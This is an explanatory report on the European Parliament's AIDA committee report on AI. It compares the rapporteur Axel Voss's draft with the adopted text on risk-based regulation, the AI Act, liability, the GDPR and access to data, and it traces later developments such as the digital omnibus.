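# The European Parliament's AIDA report on AI regulation, risk-based rules and data protection

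## The committee, its report and the laws under discussion

The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) was a temporary committee of the European Parliament. From September 2020 to March 2022, its members studied how artificial intelligence would affect the European Union's economy, security and democracy, and how the EU should respond. They produced one long report, and the full Parliament adopted its recommendations as a resolution on 3 May 2022.

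The report's recommendations range from 5G networks to autonomous weapons. The two legal questions they cover are how strictly the EU should regulate AI and whether its data protection rules hinder AI development. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had already published a bill to regulate AI, the AI Act proposal, on 21 April 2021. The data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), was in force. AIDA had no power to amend the bill or the GDPR.

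### What AIDA could and could not do

Parliament asked the committee to explore the impact of AI on the EU economy and its sectors, analyse how countries outside the EU were approaching the technology, and set out next steps, according to *AIDA Adopts Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (Pingen, 2022). *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence* (Bertuzzi, 2022) describes the committee's subject as AI's "horizontal impact", meaning that it cut across fields that Parliament's permanent committees normally handle separately.

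The committee held hearings on six themes: health, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme), external policy and security, competitiveness, democracy and the labour market. It issued a working paper on each between February and June 2021. The report has five chapters. The second uses the six themes as case studies, and the fourth, a "roadmap" for making the EU a leader in AI, contains most of the recommendations. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was the rapporteur, the MEP responsible for drafting the report and negotiating its text with the other political groups.

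The committee's work could lead only to advice because, under Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union, Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) can normally pass a law only if the Commission has proposed it. A committee writes an own-initiative report when it has no such proposal to consider. If the full Parliament adopts the report, the result is a resolution, which states Parliament's opinion but does not bind anyone, including the Commission.

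Parliament has a stronger instrument than a resolution. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of all MEPs can formally ask the Commission for a bill, and the Commission must give its reasons if it declines. MEPs did this for AI in October 2020, when they asked for legislation on ethics and on civil liability. AIDA's report was not a request of that kind. According to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022) for 3 May, MEPs adopted only a motion for a resolution on AIDA's file. That afternoon they also adopted a draft legislative act on the rules for European elections, one of the few subjects on which the Treaties let Parliament draft the law itself.

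In paragraph 158 of his *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age*, Voss (2021) argued that Parliament needed "an ad hoc digital committee with legislative powers". In the matching paragraph of the adopted report, 297, the committee makes no such demand and simply asks the Commission, the member states and Parliament's relevant committees to follow up on the roadmap.

### Four versions of one text

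The official draft, dated 2 November 2021, has 165 numbered paragraphs. Voss presented it a week later. Like all parliamentary drafts, it opens with the words "The European Parliament" and continues in paragraphs that begin "Notes", "Warns" or "Concludes", so a newcomer can easily mistake it for Parliament's position when it was still only Voss's.

The official draft was also incomplete, because Parliament limits the number of characters in such reports and the roadmap did not fit. In a note at the end, Voss said that many important recommendations in Chapter 4 were missing and promised to table every dropped paragraph as an amendment on 6 December. The cuts included the recommendations on the GDPR, so the official draft does not show what Voss wanted done to that law. The effect of the limit is visible in paragraphs 145 to 154, where each heading has only one paragraph under it.

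Voss published the full draft on his own website on 9 November, with the recommendations cut from the official draft shown in yellow. This version, *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (Voss, 2021), has the same title and reference number as the official draft but runs to 55 pages instead of 37. Its paragraphs are unnumbered (each has a "0" in front of it), so quotations from it cannot be given paragraph numbers. It had no formal standing, but it is good evidence of what the rapporteur wanted.

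Text in a rapporteur's draft stays in unless a majority changes or deletes it, whereas an amendment gets in only if a majority votes for it. The paragraphs Voss had dropped therefore had a harder route into the report, as amendments, than the ones he had kept, and they were among many other amendments. One volume, the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021), is 169 pages long and covers only numbers 826 to 1108. The first amendment in it, from Ibán García Del Blanco and four other MEPs, concerns paragraph 104, where Voss had called for a properly funded mechanism to supervise the enforcement of future AI laws across the EU. Negotiators then combined many of the competing amendments into compromise texts.

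AIDA adopted the report on 22 March 2022, with 25 members in favour, 2 against and 6 abstaining. The committee's mandate ended the next day, according to the minutes of the meeting, published by the European Parliament (2022). The report went to the full Parliament on 5 April as document A9-0088/2022, under Voss's name. The European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), an official summary of the committee text, describes it as his own-initiative report, although the contents of the adopted version were the committee's.

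The adopted report has 304 paragraphs, nearly twice as many as the official draft, and much of the retained text has a different meaning. One change looks like a correction. In paragraph 7 of the draft, Voss put AI's expected contribution to the world economy by 2030 at 11 billion euros, while *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (Voss, 2022) puts it at 11 trillion. Other changes were political. In paragraph 4, Voss had described digital tools as instruments of manipulation in the hands of authoritarian states and their proxies; the committee named "some corporate actors" alongside autocratic governments. Voss also wanted the benefits of AI to guide regulation (paragraph 156 of the draft), while the committee wanted both benefits and risks to guide it (paragraph 295 of the adopted report).

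The resolution of 3 May 2022 is the fourth version, and the only one that represents Parliament's position. MEPs passed it by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. Its full text appeared in December 2022 in the C series of the EU's Official Journal, which carries information and notices (binding laws go in the L series).

In plenary, MEPs voted on amendments as well as on the whole text, according to *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, a page in HowTheyVote.eu's independent database of roll-call votes. The conclusions show little sign of changes. The Official Journal text, consulted here in its Polish edition, the European Parliament's *Sztuczna inteligencja w epoce cyfrowej* (2022), has 304 paragraphs, as the committee's report does, and its concluding paragraphs match the committee's in substance. In paragraph 298, for example, Parliament asks for a regulatory environment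 that protects fundamental rights and for a "competitive, accessible and fair data economy". Amendments could still have reworded paragraphs without changing the numbering, so the resolution is the text to quote for the exact wording of Parliament's position.

### The explanatory statement

After its 304 paragraphs, the adopted report has an explanatory statement of about two pages, in which the rapporteur introduces the work in his own words. He is responsible for the statement, and MEPs do not vote on it in committee or in plenary, so it is not part of the position Parliament adopted.

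This matters because Voss did not update the statement to match the new text. The version in the adopted report lacks the note about the character limit but is otherwise nearly identical to the one from November 2021. Meanwhile, the committee had rewritten the paragraphs before the statement and changed the outline of the report printed after it. The last part of the roadmap, called "Security and military deterrence" in the draft, had become "Security".

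The document therefore contains two views, Voss's and the committee's. In the statement, Voss still writes that the EU "currently does not meet any of the preconditions" for capturing the potential of AI. The committee says more mildly in paragraph 297 that the EU is far from fulfilling its aspiration to be competitive. Voss also recommends using AI for its benefits "instead of focusing on threats", which is hard to reconcile with the committee's insistence in paragraph 295 on weighing both.

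The statement and the resolution differ more on data. Voss writes in the statement that current frameworks do not provide for timely access to data or enough sharing of it, and need to be "revised and extended". Paragraph 298 of the resolution does not call for this revision, and it includes a concern missing from the statement, that a few companies' dominance of the data economy could spread to AI. The 495 MEPs who backed the resolution did not vote on the statement, so it is inaccurate to quote the statement as Parliament's view.

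### The GDPR

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to almost every organisation that handles information about people in the EU. Its main concepts are easiest to see in medical research, a case that AIDA's members had in mind. Suppose a hospital holds a million scans and a company wants to train a diagnostic system on them.

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A scan labelled with a patient number is personal data if somebody can link the number back to the patient. The law does not cover truly anonymous data.

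A legal basis is the ground that makes processing lawful. Article 6 lists six, including consent, a contract, a legal obligation and the "legitimate interests" of the organisation. Article 9 adds stricter conditions for health data.

Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect data for a specific purpose and may not then use it for an incompatible one. The hospital took the scans to treat patients, so it has to ask whether training a commercial product is compatible with that. (Scientific research gets favourable treatment here, provided that safeguards are in place.)

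Data minimisation limits the hospital to the personal data that the purpose requires. If the scans are enough, the hospital should not use the patients' full medical files.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a person can withdraw it at any time. It is only one of the six legal bases, which people often overlook in debates about AI.

The friction arises because developers of machine-learning systems tend to want a lot of data, often collected for another reason, and may not know in advance which parts will be useful. In the full draft, Voss complained that limits on time and purpose, together with differing interpretations in the member states, had left health researchers in legal uncertainty, and that specific consent requirements hindered the reuse of medical data. One of the disputes over the report was whether to revise the GDPR or apply it more consistently.

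### The AI Act proposal

The Commission took a different route with AI. The GDPR applies to personal data in general, whereas the Commission built its AI bill on a risk-based approach, in which the legal duties depend on how likely a use of AI is to cause harm and how severe that harm could be. People usually describe the scheme as having four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** Article 5 of the proposal would have banned a short list of practices. They included social scoring by public authorities, manipulation by subliminal techniques that causes harm, and, with exceptions, the live use of facial recognition and similar systems by police in public places.
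- **High risk.** This level covered AI in products that already needed outside safety checks, such as medical devices, and AI in eight listed areas, including recruitment, education, credit scoring (as part of access to essential services), policing and border control. Providers would have had to manage risks, document the system, use suitable data and allow for human oversight. Before selling it they would also have had to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the legal requirements. Depending on the system, the provider or an outside body would carry out that check.
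- **Limited risk.** Here the main duty was openness. People should know that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
- **Minimal risk.** Everything else, from spam filters to most video games, would have faced no new obligations, only voluntary codes of conduct.

The bill was still at an early stage while AIDA was working. It was little more than six months old when Voss presented his draft, and Parliament did not settle until December 2021 that the internal market and civil liberties committees would lead on it jointly. AIDA had no formal role, so any influence its recommendations had on the law would have to come through the several AIDA members who worked on the bill. Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the two rapporteurs for the AI Act, both sat on AIDA, and Tudorache chaired it. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, another member, put her name to 113 amendments to the bill, according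 to Parltrack's *Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2021/0106(COD)*.

Benifei and Tudorache's draft on the AI Act is dated 20 April 2022, less than two weeks before the vote on AIDA's resolution. One online copy is wrongly titled *European Parliament adopts its position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), because the rapporteurs had written the draft in Parliament's voice. Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's files, lists amendments in the two lead committees dated 13 June 2022. Parliament did not adopt its negotiating position until June 2023, and the law followed in 2024. When MEPs voted on AIDA's recommendations, nearly everything in the bill could still change, including which uses of AI belonged at which risk level.

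## Which AI uses should be regulated, and how strictly

Voss and the committee both started from the idea that lawmakers should regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. Voss pointed out in paragraph 77 of the official draft that the same kind of drone can serve a hobbyist or an army. Under both texts, lawmakers would therefore identify a use, judge how much harm it could do, and attach duties in proportion.

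Voss held to this idea more rigidly than the committee did. In paragraph 108 he wrote that intervention should depend "solely" on the type of risk a use creates. In the adopted report, the committee wrote that it is "not always" AI as a technology that needs regulation (paragraph 133), which leaves room for some rules on the technology itself.

### Sorting uses into high and low risk

In these paragraphs, Voss's text and the committee's both divide AI systems into high-risk and low-risk, while the Commission's proposal had four levels. Voss called the vast majority of AI systems "almost or even completely risk-free" (paragraph 14). The committee wrote that a majority are low-risk and that "some" uses need safeguards if the law does not already provide them (paragraph 17). Neither cited evidence for these proportions.

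To decide which uses are high-risk, Voss listed several criteria in paragraph 109:

- the concrete use and its context
- the complexity and autonomy of the system
- the likelihood of the worst case
- the severity and irreversibility of the harm
- the techniques used
- the company's governance arrangements

In paragraph 134, the committee kept the use, the context and the probability, severity and irreversibility of harm as criteria for regulating AI. It dropped complexity, autonomy, techniques and governance, and tied the harm to breaches of fundamental rights and of health and safety rules in EU law.

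These deletions bring the committee's test closer to the original idea than Voss's own. Under the draft, two products doing the same job could have landed in different classes because they differed in complexity or technique. Because the draft also counted governance, a firm could have argued that its good internal controls made its product low-risk, and so escaped the duties meant to ensure good controls. However, Voss asked about the worst case, while the committee asked about harm that "can be expected", which, read literally, gives less weight to rare disasters. The link to existing law also fits poorly with paragraph 97, where the committee asked lawmakers to look at broader societal harms as well as risks to individuals, because some of those harms may breach no existing rule.

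For low-risk uses, Voss wanted businesses to regulate themselves by choosing whatever measures "deliver the best outcomes" (108). The committee thought many of these uses may need transparency requirements for end users and consumers (133), similar to the Commission's duties for chatbots and deepfakes. Voss also wrote in paragraph 115 that compulsory self-identification of AI systems seemed very useful where they affect consumers or interfere with fundamental rights, so his position was closer to the committee's than his support for self-regulation suggests.

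Voss similarly sorted ethical principles into three groups in paragraphs 111 to 113: mandatory ones such as respect for human dignity, good practices such as explainability, and sustainability. Most developers would have had to follow only the mandatory group. In paragraph 137, the committee kept most of these principles but not his rule about who must follow which.

Voss also proposed a "B2B exclusion" for AI that one business sells to another (110). He argued that consumers need legal protection, but companies can settle liability between themselves by contract, faster and at less cost. He added that new legal duties burden start-ups most and deter their investors. The committee accepted the point about contracts in paragraph 136 but removed the exclusion. It wrote that small businesses may themselves need legislation to protect them from dominant suppliers who lock them in or know far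 more than they do. Another problem with Voss's argument is that a contract protects only the people who sign it, and businesses often buy AI to make decisions about other people, such as tenants, borrowers or job applicants.

### What high-risk developers would owe

The two texts disagree most about who should check a high-risk system before it goes on sale. In paragraph 117, Voss considered a compulsory self-assessment robust enough, as long as authorities monitor the market and can act afterwards. He warned that heavier conformity assessments could make some companies economically unviable. The committee kept the self-assessment in paragraph 141 but added data protection impact assessments and third-party conformity assessments. It wrote only that this combination "could be useful" and did not specify which systems need an outside assessor. It also wanted free standards and guidance for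 small companies, written with their involvement.

Outside assessment may not address every risk. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for Parliament's industry committee, found that the AI Act extends product-safety methods to areas such as human rights, where conventional checks may not work well. For example, tests of whether a hiring tool is fair are less settled than tests of whether a lift's brakes hold.

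A more technical dispute concerned the Commission's proposal to require training data to be complete and free of errors. Voss wanted lawmakers to revisit this requirement, arguing that no data set is free of bias and that attempts to "de-bias" algorithms completely are often misguided (114). The committee agreed in paragraph 138 that error-free data is "near impossible to achieve", and added that even a tested system can give biased results when real conditions differ from its data. It asked for more transparency about data sets and algorithms and wanted the EU to consider mandatory human rights checks early in development, but it did not ask for the requirement to be changed. The final AI Act is closer to Voss's position, requiring data to be complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible".

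Voss and the committee both accepted that transparency and explainability duties will not always be workable (paragraphs 115 and 139). Voss would also have weighed these duties against trade secrets and the value competitors could get from exposed data. The committee mentioned trade secrets only as something to protect from illegal practices such as industrial espionage, which is no reason to refuse a regulator an explanation. In paragraph 142, on high-risk systems, the committee wrote that a system's output and reasoning "should always be comprehensible by humans". That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 139, and the committee offered no way to choose between them.

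Paragraph 142 also deals with emergency controls. Voss had wanted developers of high-risk systems to keep secure logs of what the algorithm did and to build in "kill switches", so that a person could halt the system at any moment (118). The committee kept the logs, renamed the switches "stop buttons" and asked for them only "where relevant". It added that a human should remain "in the loop", taking part in the process while the system runs. Asking for stop buttons only where relevant seems sensible, since they are more useful on a factory robot than on a program that ranks documents.

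### Who pays for the damage

The two texts largely agree on liability. Fault-based liability normally requires a victim to prove that somebody was careless, while strict liability requires proof only of the damage and its cause. Voss and the committee both wanted strict liability for high-risk systems, with compulsory insurance, and a presumption of fault for the rest (121 and 146). The presumption spares the victim from proving carelessness, and in the committee's version the operator can rebut it by showing that it met its duty of care. Voss wanted the new claims to be brought against the operator because it controls the risk and is often the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the damage at the lowest cost.

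They also agreed that national fault-based rules and the Product Liability Directive, the EU law on damage from defective products, could together cover most cases (119 and 143). Voss thought it necessary to extend the legal definitions of "product" and "producer" to software and data suppliers (120), while the committee treated this as an option (145). He proposed a limited new liability mechanism, but the committee preferred coordinated adjustments to existing EU and national rules and looked forward to a Commission bill on AI liability. The Commission published that bill in September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

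### A start-up that sells CV-screening software

Suppose a start-up sells software that reads CVs, scores the applicants and gives employers a shortlist. The software can harm applicants even though its customers are businesses. If it has learned from an employer's past decisions, it may mark women down because the employer used to hire men.

Under Voss's draft, the start-up could not be sure whether its system was high-risk. The seriousness of discrimination and the difficulty of restoring a lost job suggest that it would be. The start-up could reply that its system is simple, that a recruiter takes the final decision and that it tests for bias, all of which could count in its favour under paragraph 109. If the use were high-risk, the start-up would have to complete a self-assessment, keep logs and provide a kill switch, and the operator would be strictly liable and need insurance. Whether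 the operator is the start-up or the employer would depend on who controls the risk. The B2B exclusion might then remove many of these requirements. Voss did not define how far it reached, but a start-up selling to employers is the sort of company he had in mind. The applicants, who have no contract with the start-up, would have to rely largely on existing discrimination and data protection law.

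The adopted report would most naturally class the start-up's hiring tool as high risk. Discrimination in hiring breaches a fundamental right, and in paragraph 16 the committee named racial and sex discrimination among the harms that AI already causes when people deploy it without safeguards. The report has no exclusion for business-to-business products. The start-up would have to assess its own risks, perhaps pay an outside assessor, keep logs and make its scores comprehensible. It would also face strict liability and need insurance. In paragraph 203 the committee asked employers to be open about their use of AI at work and wanted algorithmic decisions to be contestable and, where relevant, reversible. That paragraph concerns workers, so applying it to job applicants takes a small step of interpretation.

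The AI Act proposal would have immediately classified the start-up's product as high-risk, because Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, included software for screening or filtering job applications. Besides the general high-risk duties on risk management, documentation, data and human oversight, the start-up would have had to build in logging, meet accuracy and cybersecurity requirements, register the product in an EU database and monitor it after sale.

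It would also have carried out its own conformity assessment, because the Commission reserved outside assessment for only certain biometric systems among the Annex III uses. On this point, the Commission's bill was closer to Voss's position than to the committee's.

The AI Act of 2024 keeps the classification, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software as an example of high risk. The start-up has largely the same duties as under the proposal, again with self-assessment, and employers must tell applicants that they are using such a system. As the law stands in December 2026, none of these duties applies until 2 December 2027. For now, the start-up's main obligations under the Act are to avoid the banned practices and to support its staff's understanding of AI. The Act has no rules on compensating applicants, so it lacks the strict liability backed by insurance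 that both Voss and the committee wanted.

### The report's view of the AI Act proposal

Voss and the committee both backed the design of the Commission's bill. They agreed with the Commission's 2020 White Paper that the EU needed a risk-based legal framework (106 and 131). They also wanted new digital laws to take the form of regulations, which apply directly in every member state, rather than directives, which each state must write into its own law (103 and 121). In paragraph 117 of the adopted report, the committee asked for a "horizontal" framework, meaning one law for all sectors, that would favour innovation and protect fundamental rights.

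Much of their enthusiasm came from the hope of a first-mover advantage. After the EU passed the GDPR, many foreign companies adopted its standards to keep doing business in Europe, an influence known as the "Brussels effect". Voss wrote that the Commission hoped to repeat this with AI, and that the world's first AI law could help the EU set international standards (86). He thought the EU was behind the US and China in virtually every category except regulation, where it was ahead (99). The committee repeated the first-mover argument but added that the EU would need to coordinate regulation with international partners (104). Neither offered evidence that passing a law first makes a region's companies more competitive.

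Voss wanted lawmakers to align their definition of AI with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies (107). The committee said only that the OECD's terms could serve as inspiration (132). The choice affected how much software the law would cover. The Commission had defined AI partly by a list of techniques, including statistical methods that ordinary software also uses. The OECD instead defined AI by what a system does, which is to pursue human-defined objectives and produce predictions, recommendations or decisions with some autonomy. The final AI Act's definition is close to the OECD's.

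The draft and the committee's version differed on who should supervise the law. In paragraph 104 of the draft, Voss preferred a European AI Board to a "costly new EU Agency", and wanted it to include data protection, fundamental rights, cybersecurity, consumer and standards bodies as well as national authorities. In paragraph 127 of its version, the committee asked only for consistent coordination and enforcement across the EU. Lawmakers eventually created a board and also an AI Office inside the Commission. That avoided a new agency, but Graux and colleagues questioned whether an office without its own legal personality or protected budget can be independent.

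### Models that have no single use

The scheme depends on lawmakers being able to name a system's use, but general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, have many. One company trains the model and others build products on it, so the same model may screen CVs for one customer and write advertisements for another.

The committee did not plan for general-purpose models. In paragraph 15 it called AI "narrow" or "weak", able to solve only clearly defined tasks in niches such as chess or image recognition. In paragraph 16 it classed "general AI" as hypothetical and reported doubts about whether current technology could achieve it, where Voss had written of "significant doubts". But a general-purpose model need not match human intelligence, so doubts about general AI do not rule out such models. The claim in paragraph 15 was already wrong in 2022. OpenAI had released GPT-3,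 which could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task, in June 2020, three months before AIDA began work.

If the CV start-up builds its product on somebody else's model, a purely use-based law puts all the duties on the start-up. It has to answer for training data it has never seen, while the model's developer may have no duties because it does not offer a hiring tool itself. Contracts are unlikely to solve this, because a small company has little bargaining power over a large model developer. The committee recognised the general problem in paragraph 136, which discusses dominant suppliers and unequal information, but did not apply the point to models. A use-based law also cannot easily deal with dangers that come from what a model is capable of, whoever uses it. The criteria that the committee deleted from Voss's list, such as complexity, autonomy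 and technique, would have fitted this problem better than the ones it kept.

Parliament and the Council dealt with it by adding a separate chapter to the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give technical information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers have some exemptions. Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test for dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

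These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. They add to the use-based rules. The start-up's product is still high-risk, but the start-up is now entitled to information from the model's developer. The chapter clearly departs from Voss's principle that rules should depend solely on use, though the committee's wording, "not always", allows for this.

### The high-risk rules after the digital omnibus

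The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of its digital omnibus. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It moved the Annex III rules to 2 December 2027 and the product rules to 2 August 2028.

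Lawmakers explained the delay by saying that technical standards, national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament briefing. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models and was instead pointing developers to a code of practice, which does not carry that presumption.

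AIDA anticipated part of the delay in standards and, in paragraph 124 of the adopted report, urged the Commission to speed up its requests to the standards bodies. The delay also weakens the first-mover argument, since the EU passed its law early but still lacks most of the standards that other countries were supposed to copy.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly provided more time. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, a complaint close to Voss's in 2021. Her description of the changes is fair for the CV start-up, because its product stays high-risk and most of its duties still apply, but sixteen months later.

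Besides giving manufacturers more time, the European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that AI which only assists users or improves a machine's performance does not count as high-risk on that basis. They also allowed the Commission to limit AI Act duties where product laws already give equivalent protection, and extended some of the relief for small companies to slightly larger ones. They tightened the law in one area by banning AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

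## Data protection and access to data

The AI Act regulates AI systems when companies sell or use them. The GDPR debate concerned an earlier stage, when developers gather training data. Voss argued that AI needs large amounts of good data, that the GDPR restricts how developers collect and reuse it, and that European developers fall behind as a result.

### Voss's complaints about the GDPR

Voss made this case in four paragraphs of the official draft. In paragraph 25 he blamed the GDPR for "lengthy delays to scientific discoveries" and a heavy bureaucratic burden in health research. The only source he cited there was a 2021 report on international transfers of health data, which is a different problem from reusing a hospital's records within the same country.

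In paragraph 59 he objected to the law's design. He wrote that autonomous AI systems are "at odds" with the duty to inform people about the use of their data, and with purpose limitation, data minimisation and restrictions on secondary use.

He also linked strict data protection to bias (68). If the rules leave developers with too little data, a system may work badly for groups that barely appear in the data. This can happen, but more data helps only if it includes those groups. Voss also doubted that more diverse data could remove every bias (69). He listed strict data protection rules among the handicaps that European developers face but their American and Chinese rivals do not (92).

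### The remedies in the full draft

The official draft has no remedy for these complaints, because the character limit cut its data chapter to one paragraph. In the full draft, Voss proposed a "limited revision" of the GDPR that would replace or reinterpret several of its central concepts, including purpose limitation, data minimisation, the duties to inform people and keep records of processing, restrictions on secondary use, and informed consent. These make up a large part of the law, so "limited" understates the revision. Whether he meant to replace or reinterpret the concepts also matters, because regulators and courts can reinterpret a concept but only lawmakers can replace one.

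Voss wanted to replace data minimisation with "data sovereignty", meaning that users would decide for themselves how others use their data. The person would then set the limit on what is collected, whereas at present the purpose of the processing sets it, even if the person would happily hand over more. This gives people more freedom in principle, but it relies on them understanding what they agree to, and Voss wanted to loosen informed consent in the same paragraph. He did not explain how people would exercise their sovereignty if consent and the duty to inform them both became weaker.

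Voss also wanted the law to state clearly that data protection is not an absolute right and that lawmakers and courts must balance it against other rights, such as the right to life and the freedom to conduct a business. This would have changed less than it seems to, because Recital 4, in the GDPR's introductory text, already contains almost the same statement. Moving it into a binding article might have encouraged authorities to give more weight to competing interests, but they would still have had to respect the right to data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above the GDPR.

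Other proposals dealt with national differences. Voss wanted to make the GDPR's consistency mechanism compulsory. National authorities coordinate their decisions through this mechanism, which already binds them in some cross-border disputes. Voss also wanted fewer "opening clauses", which let member states add to or vary the GDPR's rules.

### What the committee adopted instead

The committee kept most of Voss's account of the data shortage but removed the blame he had placed on the GDPR. On health research, it asked for "efficient and uniform application" of the law and wrote that legal uncertainty causes delays "in some cases" (35). It deleted the claim that AI conflicts with GDPR principles and wrote that more consistent interpretation and better guidance would help developers (75). It still listed too little data as a cause of bias but did not connect this shortage to data protection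 (93).

In paragraph 110 the committee agreed that European developers face a data problem that American and Chinese developers do not, but attributed it to the incomplete digital single market. Neither Voss nor the committee offered evidence for their own explanation. The committee's explanation is plausible for factory or transport data scattered across 27 countries, but weaker for personal data, because completing the single market would not by itself remove the GDPR's limits on reuse.

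Paragraph 153 contains the main recommendation on the GDPR. The committee wanted authorities to apply the consistency mechanism "effectively and swiftly", align their interpretations and have more resources, including technical expertise. It dropped the "limited revision", data sovereignty, the statement about absolute rights and the request for fewer opening clauses. Dropping that request weakens the recommendation, because better coordination can settle disagreements about what the GDPR means but cannot remove differences that the GDPR expressly allows, including in health research.

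The committee also looked for ways to use data without amending the law. It noted that researchers and companies often choose not to share data because they cannot tell whether it is anonymous enough (154). It therefore asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, for guidelines based on specific cases and for a checklist of requirements (155). It also admitted that modern AI can re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data (155), so a checklist could reduce legal uncertainty but would not guarantee privacy.

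Paragraph 157, which the committee took almost unchanged from the full draft, recommends research on privacy-preserving techniques. One example is federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train a shared model on their own computers and exchange model updates instead of the underlying records. Another is synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. Both can still reveal information about individuals if developers use them carelessly.

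The committee asked the EDPB for more guidance on transfers outside the EU (156). Voss had wanted to spare researchers and companies from assessing foreign laws themselves before each transfer. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice had struck down Privacy Shield, the arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. Voss had asked for a "workable system" with the necessary safeguards, while the committee wanted any new arrangement to comply fully with the GDPR, the Charter and every aspect of the judgment (159). The Commission approved a replacement in July 2023, and the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025.

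### Getting data to developers

Much of the committee's data policy concerned data that companies and governments hold but do not share. The committee supported a single European data space, with separate spaces for sectors such as health, where organisations could exchange data under common technical standards (147 and 150). It also asked the Commission to clarify who may use non-personal data that several parties helped create, such as the readings from a connected machine.

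Voss and the committee both preferred voluntary data sharing under fair contracts. Voss wanted to encourage it with subsidies or tax breaks. The committee left out these incentives and added that contracts may not give small companies adequate access, because such companies have less bargaining power and expertise (148). The committee expected data marketplaces, where holders offer data for sale or licence, to help.

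Voss and the committee differed more on competition policy. Voss proposed "safe harbours and block exemptions", which would have shielded data-pooling companies from some competition rules. In paragraph 151 the committee instead offered clearer guidance and warned that data cooperation must never help companies form cartels or keep out new rivals. It also wanted competition authorities to have the resources to counter the concentration of data in a few companies. Pooling can help small firms match a large firm's data, but an exemption could also let the largest firms pool theirs.

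The committee told member states to implement the Open Data Directive quickly and publish valuable government data sets in machine-readable form, ideally free of charge (152). Maps, weather records and traffic statistics are useful for many AI systems, and publishing them raises few privacy problems. These measures would be much less helpful to developers who need medical records.

### A hospital that wants to reuse old scans

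Suppose the hospital with a million scans now wants to work with a company to train a model that detects tumours. Removing the patients' names is not enough to escape the GDPR, since the hospital may keep a key linking each scan to a patient, and a head scan can show the shape of a face. (Scans of patients who have died fall outside the GDPR, although national law may protect them.)

Article 5 of the GDPR eases purpose limitation, which looks like the main obstacle to reusing a hospital's scans for an AI model. It treats further use for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the hospital has suitable safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. The GDPR's recitals describe research broadly enough to include privately funded work and technological development. Data minimisation is also less of a barrier than Voss implied, because it lets the hospital use as many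 scans as the model needs, even a million.

To use health data, the hospital needs an exception under Article 9, either the patients' explicit consent or a research exception based on EU or national law. National laws differ on when researchers may proceed without consent, so a project that is lawful in one country may need a different design in another. The hospital must also tell patients about the new purpose. The GDPR exempts organisations from this duty when informing people would take disproportionate effort, but only if they obtained the data from someone else. The company might therefore be exempt while the hospital is not, even though the hospital has to trace thousands of former patients.

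The official draft would not have changed any of this. In the full draft, Voss asked for a separate health chapter in the GDPR and less need for additional consent in medical research. He also wanted an opt-out to be enough when public bodies or public-private partnerships, but not companies working alone, train AI for the public good. A public hospital, for example, could have announced a project and used the scans of everyone who did not object.

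The adopted report would not have changed the hospital's legal duties. The hospital would have had more guidance on health data (245), a code of conduct "in full compliance with the GDPR" (246) and, in time, access to a European health data space. These measures would help a hospital whose lawyers disagree about what the law allows, but not one whose national law clearly requires consent.

The EU has since moved towards Voss's opt-out without rewriting the GDPR. Under the European Health Data Space Regulation, adopted in 2025, hospitals will have to make many kinds of health data available for approved research, including training algorithms. Developers will apply to a national body for a permit and work in a secure computing environment, and patients will be able to opt out. Most of these rules apply from March 2029.

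### Does the GDPR hold developers back?

Parliament's research service had examined the conflict before Voss wrote his draft. In *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence* (2020), which Voss lists in the opening pages of his draft, Giovanni Sartor concluded that the law needed no major change to deal with AI. He argued that authorities could interpret purpose limitation flexibly, and that minimisation can mean making data harder to link to individuals instead of reducing its quantity. He also found that the GDPR leaves many questions about AI unanswered, which creates uncertainty and cost.

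This is much closer to the committee's position than to Voss's. But Sartor's study is a legal analysis of how authorities could apply the GDPR, and it does not measure what companies did once the law was in force.

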